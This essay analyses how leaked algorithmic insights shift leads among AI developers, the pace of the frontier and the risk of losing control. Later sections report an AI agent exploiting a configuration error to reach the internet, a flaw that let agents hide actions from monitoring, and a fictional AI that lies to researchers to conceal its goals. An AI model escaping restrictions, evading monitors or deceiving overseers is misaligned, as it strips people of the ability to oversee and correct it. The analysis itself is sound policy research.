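The calculation assumed that a technique multiplies effective compute by the same factor for everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models of several sizes with older and newer techniques. The largest difference was between the transformer and the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about 1/29 to reach a higher level.

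The researchers extended these trends to the scale of 2023 and estimate that algorithms had improved about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. At small scales, the improvement was less than 100-fold, so a small developer that had obtained every secret of those years would have gained much less than a large one. Two changes, the move to the transformer and the better rule for dividing a training budget, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

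A serious weakness of this evidence is that it comes from small models. The largest had 29 million learned numbers, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model has, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate the trends across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing power. The results also seem to conflict with those of Mertens and colleagues, who found that secret techniques had the greatest effect below the frontier, but the two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at network design and word prediction, while exam scores also reflect data, distillation and fine-tuning, which can help small models a great deal.

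*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes down an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only as long as T is larger than A. Take a recipient with T = 10 and A = 10, whose capability is 100. If it steals algorithms with A = 1,000, its capability is still 100. A rival with the same old algorithms but T = 1,000 would go from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Real techniques are presumably less extreme.

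Scale dependence can also make a leak more valuable, provided the recipient has the chips. Some techniques show a benefit only in expensive experiments. Many others look promising in small tests but fail in large ones, according to a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, cited by Epoch AI. A leaked list of what worked at full scale would spare the recipient those experiments. The estimates of algorithmic progress do not include this saving, because they count only the computing power that goes into the models themselves.

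### Know-how and fit

A recipient may also lack the unwritten know-how that makes a technique work. Gundlach and colleagues had this problem when they tried to train a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, the classic textbook procedure for adjusting a model's numbers. They found it nearly impossible to get the procedure to work when the model processed more than 128 examples at a time. For years researchers had thought the method unsuited to transformers, until another team found settings with which it performed almost as well as the main alternative. Someone who received the technique without those settings might have concluded that it was worthless.

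Other techniques work well only where they were developed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions innovations that are specific to a company's combination of models, hardware and agentic scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). A method that speeds up training on Google's chips may need extensive rewriting for Nvidia's, and the rewritten version may give a smaller speedup.

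The gains from different techniques also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements to the LSTM baseline one at a time and multiplied the results to get an expected total gain of 21.7×, but all the improvements together gave 7.9×. A recipient that already has good methods should therefore expect a stolen technique to add less than its inventor reports, and in the extreme case nothing. The researchers also show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The gain from a leaked technique similarly depends on what the recipient was using before.

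### Shelf life and the case of DeepSeek-R1

A leak helps the recipient only until the recipient would have found the technique anyway. If a rival needs three months to build a stolen method into its systems and would have discovered it within eight, it benefits for five months. If it would have discovered the method within three months, it gains nothing from the theft.

Fast catch-up shortens this period. Suppose a stolen technique lets a company reach some existing level of performance with a quarter of the computing power. If the computing power needed to reach that level falls 16× a year, as in MIRI's median estimate, the company could have got the same reduction by waiting six months. At 60× a year, the wait would have been about four months. These rates already include the effect of whatever leaked during the period, so we can't tell from them how fast rivals would have caught up if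 nothing had leaked.

The best-known case of rapid reproduction involves reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version in December, but did not publish how it had trained the model. In January 2025, about four months after the preview and less than two after the full release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with its weights and a paper describing the training method. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, and according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek apparently caught up with less training compute.

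How DeepSeek managed this is partly disputed. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but distillation alone would not have revealed how OpenAI trained o1. The speed of the reproduction does not prove that anything improper happened either. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the computing power needed for a given result falls by more than half in four months. Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's result less mysterious given such rapid progress, especially if distillation helped a lot, but adds that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models catch up with American ones.

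The four months also don't fully measure how long OpenAI's insight stayed valuable. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it previewed o1, and DeepSeek may have been working on similar ideas before September. The preview also showed competitors that the approach worked. A leak of the training method that day could have saved DeepSeek four months at most, but a leak a year earlier might have saved it considerably more, because it would also have revealed that the approach was worth trying.

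## How leakage changes the pace of the whole field

Leaks help followers catch up much more readily than they speed up the frontier, meaning the performance of the best AI system anyone has built. If somebody had leaked OpenAI's training method for o1 to DeepSeek, R1 might have appeared sooner, but the best reasoning model in the world would have been no better.

### Catching up without moving the frontier

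Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of effective compute and a follower has 200. The follower steals a technique the leader already uses, which doubles the follower's effective compute to 400. The leader stays at 1,000, so its advantage shrinks from five times to two and a half times, and the frontier does not advance.

A leak moves the frontier only indirectly, for example if the follower builds on the technique and overtakes the leader. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the performance of the best models, so overtaking is hard for a laggard. A close rival with plenty of chips has a better chance. The speedrun participants who adopted PowerCool were already competing for the record, so their improvements advanced it. Mertens and colleagues expect the frontier to depend more on algorithms if the growth of computing power slows, and leaks between leading developers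 would then affect it more.

The follower's own discoveries might also reach the leader through papers, new employees or further leaks. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains why engineers ask competitors for help. They often need specialized know-how that nobody has published and that is slow and expensive to develop themselves, and the people most likely to have it work for rival firms. An engineer who asks a rival for help may well have to offer some in return.

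Or the leader might speed up because it believes a rival is closer behind, even though it learns nothing technical from the leak. It could raise money for more chips or put more people on its next model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that occur as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer with a given budget can train a better model. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

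Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual who all want to build a model with some new capability. Suppose they have 100, 10 and 1 units of computing power, and the capability takes 300 units of effective compute. If everyone's algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the large company gets there after one year, the smaller one after 3.1 years and the individual after 5.2. By the time the smaller company succeeds, the large one has 3,000 units of effective compute. The biggest spenders therefore discover new capabilities first and stay ahead even while older capabilities spread.

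This example assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish. For example, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy meant that the smaller company's algorithms improved by only 2× a year, the company would need 4.9 years instead of 3.1. A steady leak of everything it was missing would cut this back to 3.1 years. The large company would take one year in either case, because it already had the algorithms.

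Catching up helps followers most where further improvement has stopped being useful. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a slightly better method gives a developer little advantage. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a small advantage can decide who wins, so a follower that closes most of the gap may still gain little. Leaders can also reopen the gap by spending more. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at companies already spending heavily.

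### Pooling the findings of two laboratories

When leaks run both ways, each laboratory can learn something it did not know. As an illustration, suppose two laboratories each make 10 findings a year, 6 of them the same. If everything leaks between them, they have

10 + 10 − 6 = 14 findings,

so each has 40% more than it made itself. The leak has not produced any new findings, but now a single developer can combine all 14 in one model.

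The pace of progress increases by less than 40%. If all findings are equally valuable, their gains multiply, and 10 of them triple algorithmic efficiency in a year, then 14 would multiply it by 3^1.4, or about 4.7. If computing power also grows 5× a year, effective compute grows about 23× a year instead of 15×, which is a 16% faster pace on a logarithmic scale. In practice, the gains from different techniques overlap, so the increase would be smaller than 16%.

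The benefit also depends on how much the laboratories' findings differ. If they had 9 of their 10 findings in common, each would gain only one. And a leak comes too late to prevent duplicated work. Two laboratories that planned their research together could avoid duplication and produce as many as 20 different findings.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, extends this reasoning to AI systems that help with AI research, so that each improvement makes later ones easier. He defines a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

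R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain left after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while below 1 the effect dies away.

With several laboratories, an improvement at one can also raise productivity at another. For two otherwise identical laboratories, Burtsev's general formula reduces to

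R for the pair = R of each alone + √(b × c)

where b and c are the strengths of the transfer in the two directions. If each laboratory has an R of 0.7 and both transfers are 0.4, the pair has an R of 1.1. Improvements would die away at either laboratory alone, but they build up when the two share. If the transfer runs only one way, b or c is zero and the pair stays at 0.7, however much leaks, because nothing the follower discovers comes back.

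In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of laboratories took 2.8 years to go from his threshold for human-level AI to his threshold for superintelligence, with 20% less research effort than closed laboratories, which took 6.1 years. But he chose the parameters to illustrate different mechanisms, and the two scenarios also differ in how fast improvements take effect and how strongly each laboratory's own research speeds up its further research. The 3.3-year difference is therefore not an estimate of the effect of openness, and Burtsev lists the transfer between laboratories among the quantities still to be measured.

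### Weaker rewards for research

Leakage can also slow the field down by making research less profitable. Suppose a technique costs $50 million to develop and earns its owner $10 million for every month that rivals lack it. The owner earns $120 million if rivals lack it for a year, but only $40 million if it leaks after four months. The leak would leave the owner with a $10 million loss, so a developer that expected it would not have started the research.

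In the pooling example, the gain disappears if each laboratory makes about 29% fewer findings and the proportion they share stays the same (14 × 0.71 ≈ 10). The recipient has a reason to cut back on research too, since copying a finding is usually cheaper than discovering it.

Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among frontier developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that leaks could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish, which suggests the losses could be large enough to affect companies' decisions. But a company with more chips than its rivals may profit from a better algorithm even if everyone has it. Companies might also respond to leaks by guarding their techniques more closely. Or they might move money from algorithms to chips, which cannot leak, and then the frontier might not slow down at all.

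### Leaked results and leaked research methods

So far the leaked insight has been a result, such as a better way to train a model. A developer could also lose a method for automating research itself, for example software that lets AI agents propose experiments, run them and check the outcomes. The difference is easiest to see in a simple growth equation:

A(t) = A₀·exp(gt)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, t is time in years, A₀ is efficiency at the start and g is the growth rate. If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1.

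A leaked result raises A₀. If it doubles the recipient's efficiency, then

A(t) = 2·A₀·exp(gt)

and the recipient is twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, both now and in five years. At this growth rate the leak has saved it 7.6 months, and the saving never gets larger.

A leaked research method raises g. If it makes g 20% larger, then

A(t) = A₀·exp(1.2gt)

and on the first day the recipient is no better off. After one year it is 25% more efficient than it would have been, after 3.2 years twice as efficient, and after five years three times. The recipient is also producing new findings, not only using old ones, so it has a better chance of moving the frontier.

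However, the leader presumably uses the method already. If the theft only brings the follower's growth rate up to the leader's, the gap stops widening but doesn't close. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to use the method better or have other advantages, such as more chips.

A recipient also has to pay for the AI agents. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a laboratory with 500 researchers would spend $300,000 a day.

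### How far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI development has changed at the company. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, and in 2025 coding agents began writing entire files. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the 26% is uncertain, but it is harder to attribute such a steep rise to rating error alone.

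The share of work that AI leads does not show how much faster the research goes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength is the product of three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithms and the inputs to research have both grown roughly 3× a year.
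- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research is about 9% more productivity per point.

The 9% is a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The loop's strength is therefore 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. It would have to exceed 1 to sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or computing power, and that would take a gain of about 15% per point.

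A loop strength of 0.6 still amplifies the effect of a leak. If a stolen method permanently increases a laboratory's research effort by 10%, its algorithms eventually become about 10% better in this model. The resulting AI adds roughly another 6%, that improvement adds more, and the total gain comes to about 25%. Growth then returns to its old rate, but from a higher level, because research keeps getting harder. In the equation above, g stays higher permanently, which is realistic for only a few years unless the loop's strength rises above 1.

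Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. But the effect of each point is probably growing. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In METR (2026), a note from a research organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

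A shortage of computing power could slow the loop even if the agents keep improving. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If agents have to wait for chips to test their ideas, a recipient with few chips will gain little from a stolen research method. AI may also help mainly with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, in which case progress could stall once those problems are solved.

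### Industrial espionage in East Germany

Economists have better data on stolen technology from the Cold War than from AI. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants sent from the West, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to study the years 1970 to 1989. They assigned 189,725 items to industries by their keywords, then tested whether industries that received more information kept up better with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

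The comparison would mislead if the spies had concentrated on industries that were about to grow anyway. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) checked for this in an earlier version of the paper with two tests, one using only informants who were active at the start and the other using cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis, which controlled for research spending and how far behind each industry was at the start.

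Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 40% would have been about 35% without the spies. ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy think tank, reports that one standard deviation more information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points; the 2017 version gives 6.9. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level benefited most.

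Espionage helped East Germany catch up, but there is no sign that it advanced the frontier faster. It had no measurable effect on West German productivity. That does not settle whether leaks discourage the victim's research, because East and West German firms hardly competed. East German industries that received more stolen information did less research of their own, as measured by patent applications. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying of espionage, "It's a way to keep up," and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In the same article, the historian Kristie Macrakis says that East Germany successfully copied the IBM 360 computer but ran into trouble when it turned to advanced memory chips.

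Some historians doubt that espionage helped even this much. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to argue that the service wasted considerable time and money. The Diplomat (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Glitz and Meyersson answer that the programme looks like a success when all the information is counted, not only individual cases.

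The effect would probably not be the same size in AI. East Germany faced a trade embargo and had few lawful ways to get Western technology, while AI developers can read papers, study public models and hire each other's staff. Productivity over two decades is also a poor guide to the effect on a lead of a few months. Two of the patterns seem more likely to hold because they depend less on the embargo: a few items account for most of the value, and recipients near the frontier make the best use of them.

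### How quickly secrets spread

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned their secrets. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how the finished one worked within about a year.

Firms take longer to build on a rival's idea than to find out about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before American firms cited each other's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has built on an idea and published the result, whereas Mansfield recorded when rivals found out about it.

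AI insights probably spread faster than either study suggests. Code is easier to copy than a factory process, and DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. But Mansfield's data suggest that industries can keep innovating when their secrets last only about a year, which is evidence that leakage need not stop research. The data do not show how much more those firms would have invested if their secrets had been safe.

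### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the best-known theft of a technical secret, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the programme one to two years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and a shortage of uranium did much to limit its pace. AI developers who obtain leaked algorithms but lack chips are in a similar position.

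The theft did not improve American bombs, but the Soviet test affected American policy. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work to go ahead on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, so the follower's success helped advance the frontier by prompting the leader to respond. We cannot tell from one case how often this happens, and governments at the start of the Cold War had different motives from companies selling software. The time the Soviets saved is an even weaker guide to AI, because the American design of 1945 was still worth copying four years later, and few AI techniques stay valuable that long.

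## How a lost lead could raise the risk of losing control

No study has measured the effect of leaks on loss of control. AI agents have bypassed their developers' restrictions, but nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, so researchers have no outcomes to compare. The case that leaks raise the risk rests on three arguments. A developer that loses its lead has less time for safety work before a dangerous step. Leaks can also bring more developers to the frontier, and any of them might be careless. Finally, better algorithms weaken controls on computing power, because developers need less computing power to reach the same capability.

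### A lead as time for safety work

Aschenbrenner made the first argument in Situational Awareness. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe, while a lead of one to two months would mean an arms race with "no room at all to get safety right". In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the same idea in a set of plans that vary with the lead time available.

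In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how a developer could use the time a lead provides. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this can be slow. For example, a developer that catches a model deceiving its testers may have to find the cause, change the training and retrain the model.

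By the earlier estimate, a year of the leader's insights is worth about 4.9 months to a rival with plenty of chips. A leader that is six months ahead and loses a year of insights to such a rival therefore keeps

6 − 4.9 = 1.1 months.

Suppose the leader had planned four months of tests before a dangerous step, such as letting a new model run AI research by itself. With its old lead, it could have finished them two months before the rival was ready to take the same step. Now the rival will be ready almost three months before the tests end. The leader can cut the tests short, which directly raises the risk of losing control, or finish them and come second, which raises the risk only if the rival is less careful.

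This is close to the worst case, because most rivals only six months behind would already know much of what leaked. If a rival that close did lack a year of the leader's insights, it would have to be making up the difference some other way, probably with more chips. The rival would also need time to build the leaked techniques into its own systems, and the leader would keep its lead in the meantime.

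The leader's reaction depends on how large it thinks its lead is. If it doesn't know about a leak, it will continue its tests and may be surprised when the rival overtakes it. If it wrongly suspects a leak, it may cut the tests short unnecessarily.

How much a few months matter also depends on how hard the safety problem is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control as high even if the US government runs a national project to stay ahead of other countries. They favour an international halt and think researchers might need decades to learn how to resume development safely. If so, it makes little difference whether a developer has six months or one. If ordinary care is enough, one month might do. A lead matters most if the problem needs months of work, but not decades.

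Nobody knows which of these is true. Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements, and they work for MIRI, which has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. The optimistic view has no firmer support. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

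### The theft in AI 2027

In the well-known fictional scenario AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that greatly speed up its research. China, which is falling behind, steals the weights of the company's best model in early 2027, and the American lead shrinks. OpenBrain's researchers later discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could have exposed its real goals. The evidence is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to keep using the AI or go back to a weaker model.

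The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on, and its AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the United States merges its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power, brings in outside researchers, and switches to a type of model whose reasoning people can monitor. These models help solve the alignment problem.

Both endings start from the same lead of a few months, so even in the scenario, a short lead puts pressure on the decision-makers but doesn't determine what they do. In the second ending, the United States makes up for the short lead by pooling its chips.

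The thieves also take model weights, which would help them sooner than an insight would, because they could run the stolen model without training one. More importantly, the consequences of the theft are assumptions, so the scenario makes the lead-time argument easier to picture but is not evidence for it.

### How large current leads are

A leak can take away only as much lead as the developer has, and public leads are short. The median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index is about seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. So even a minor leak could matter. By the earlier arithmetic, a technique that saves a rival 10% of its computing power is worth about two weeks, or more than a quarter of a seven-week lead.

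But the index covers models that companies have made public, so it partly reflects when they choose to release them. A developer may be months ahead with a model it uses only internally.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, puts the lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased it. Others told Axios that China still lacks the chips and data to compete at the frontier, while Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might be keeping very good models private.

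ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. This difference of about seven months reflects much more than leaked secrets, because Chinese developers also distil American models, read public blog posts and copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. Insights leaked through theft and gossip at San Francisco parties account for an unknown part of it.

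Anthropic claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and the evasion of its export controls on chips. The lower end is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would gain from these measures.

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American developers held back each new model for six more months of safety testing. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might stay about the same. That would be less likely to hold if the techniques behind the models leaked during the delay, because Chinese developers could learn from those instead.

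### The lead condition in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's own rules link caution to having a lead. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in February. Under the previous version, the company committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. An appendix to the new version makes some commitments depend on competitors.

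The most important requirement applies if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Without one, it must delay further work on its models and their release, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

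A leak could remove this obligation in two ways. If a rival used leaked techniques to get close to a highly capable model, Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence that it was alone, and the commitment would never apply. If the leak happened while Anthropic was already delaying a model, the company could resume work once it believed it had lost its significant lead, without having shown that the risk was contained.

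The policy does not specify how many months make a lead significant. A developer in the earlier example might well consider six months significant but not 1.1 months. Because the condition depends on what Anthropic believes, the obligation would remain after a leak that nobody noticed and could end because of a false alarm.

Who catches up also matters. Under another commitment in the appendix, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it matches their standard. Anthropic would therefore still have to delay if it lost its lead to careful rivals, but neither commitment would require a delay if it lost its lead to a careless one.

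A lost lead removes Anthropic's promise to delay, but the company could still choose to pause, as it made explicit in a revision in April. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases the appendix does not cover. How much the loss of the promise matters depends on whether the company would delay without it.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who pushed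 for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The lead condition may soon become relevant. In November, METR published a study finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Under version 3.4, a model can count as highly capable if the rate of progress doubles. However, Anthropic measures that doubling against its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, not against what the rate would be now without AI, so METR's result would not meet the test by itself.

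### Whether developers use a lead for safety

The lead-time argument depends on developers using the time for safety, but they could instead use it to make their models more capable or earn more money. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed the training of their most advanced models.

After one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that weaknesses in its software and services had allowed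 agents to escape and reach the live internet.

The pause led to repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, separately found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pause lasted 11 days, just over a fifth of a seven-week lead.

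Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Dozens of capabilities engineers moved to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

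Anthropic says it has given up time before by holding back models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October 2026 that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

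Tech Trenches is sceptical of the latest delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. In October the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and meanwhile it kept releasing products. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Part of the effort went into protecting model weights from theft, which helps Anthropic keep its lead as well as making its models safer.

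Competition seems to have limited how long Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The company now waits 14 days, though it may use the model for safety work at once. Amodei recommends that all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

These cases are evidence that developers sometimes give up time for safety. They also show that a developer can pause without a long lead, since OpenAI stopped when the public lead at the top typically lasted a matter of weeks. But the lead-time argument is about how long a developer would pause with a larger lead, and the cases don't show that for either company. Amodei wants Congress to make waiting periods compulsory. A developer required by law to wait would still have to wait if it lost its lead, so a leak would shorten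 its safety work less.

### More developers at the frontier

A leak could raise the risk even if the leader changed nothing, because it might enable another developer to take a dangerous step. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens even if only the person who most underestimates the danger goes ahead. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes a serious mistake.

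For example, suppose that a certain training run is too dangerous, and that each developer able to carry it out has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If there are three developers and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

With six developers it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

The developers' judgments would not be fully independent, because they use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testers. If they all relied on one flawed test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. The effect of adding developers is somewhere between this case and full independence.

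The added risk also depends on who joins. If leaked insights let a fourth developer join the first three, and it has a 30% chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that at least one developer misjudges it rises from 27% to 49%. If the fourth developer's chance is only 2%, the combined chance rises to about 29%. Aschenbrenner feared that China would skip precautions that a responsible American project would take, but this was a prediction about a future race, and he offered little evidence for it.

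The events of 2026 give reason to doubt that leaders are more careful than followers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Outsiders know less about what happens inside other developers, so they can't conclude that OpenAI is unusually careless, but being at the frontier did not prevent these incidents. In the race experiment mentioned earlier, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A leak that let a follower catch up might therefore make it more cautious, but it could also tempt the former leader to take more risks.

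Safety techniques can leak too. A newcomer that learned how a leading developer detects deception in its models would be safer if it used the method. Anthropic promises in its policy to act on such information. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, and Anthropic could adopt that measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the competitor's standard. But a leak might easily include a capability technique without the accompanying safety technique, because a recipient looking for a competitive advantage would seek out the capability technique.

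A leak probably adds few developers at the frontier, since computing power explains most of the performance of the best models. If the newcomer would have reached the frontier eight months later anyway, the leak adds only eight months in which one more developer could make the mistake. That matters if the dangerous step becomes possible during those months.

### Weaker limits on computing power

Governments can restrict AI development more easily by controlling computing power than by controlling ideas, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips. The United States restricts the export of advanced chips. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and places extra duties on the model's developer. An international halt like the one Barnett and Scher propose would forbid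 dangerous training runs altogether.

Better algorithms weaken all of these measures. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ calculations today, and that governments forbid training runs larger than 10²⁵. If algorithms improve 3× a year, developers will be able to reach the capability within the limit after

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

At 6× a year, it would take about 1.3 years. If a technique that halves the computing power needed leaked to a developer improving at 3× a year, that developer could reach the capability about seven and a half months sooner.

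Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to export controls. He guessed that the controls made computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, and complained that American companies were leaking algorithmic secrets worth a threefold increase in computing power. He expected that the secrets they would develop on the way to human-level AI could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase.

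That range depends on how long the secrets are kept. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year (10^0.5), plus some further gains. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold one takes four. China would have to miss every improvement throughout that time, but DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months of that model's preview. An advantage of 3× seems easier to defend than one of 100×.

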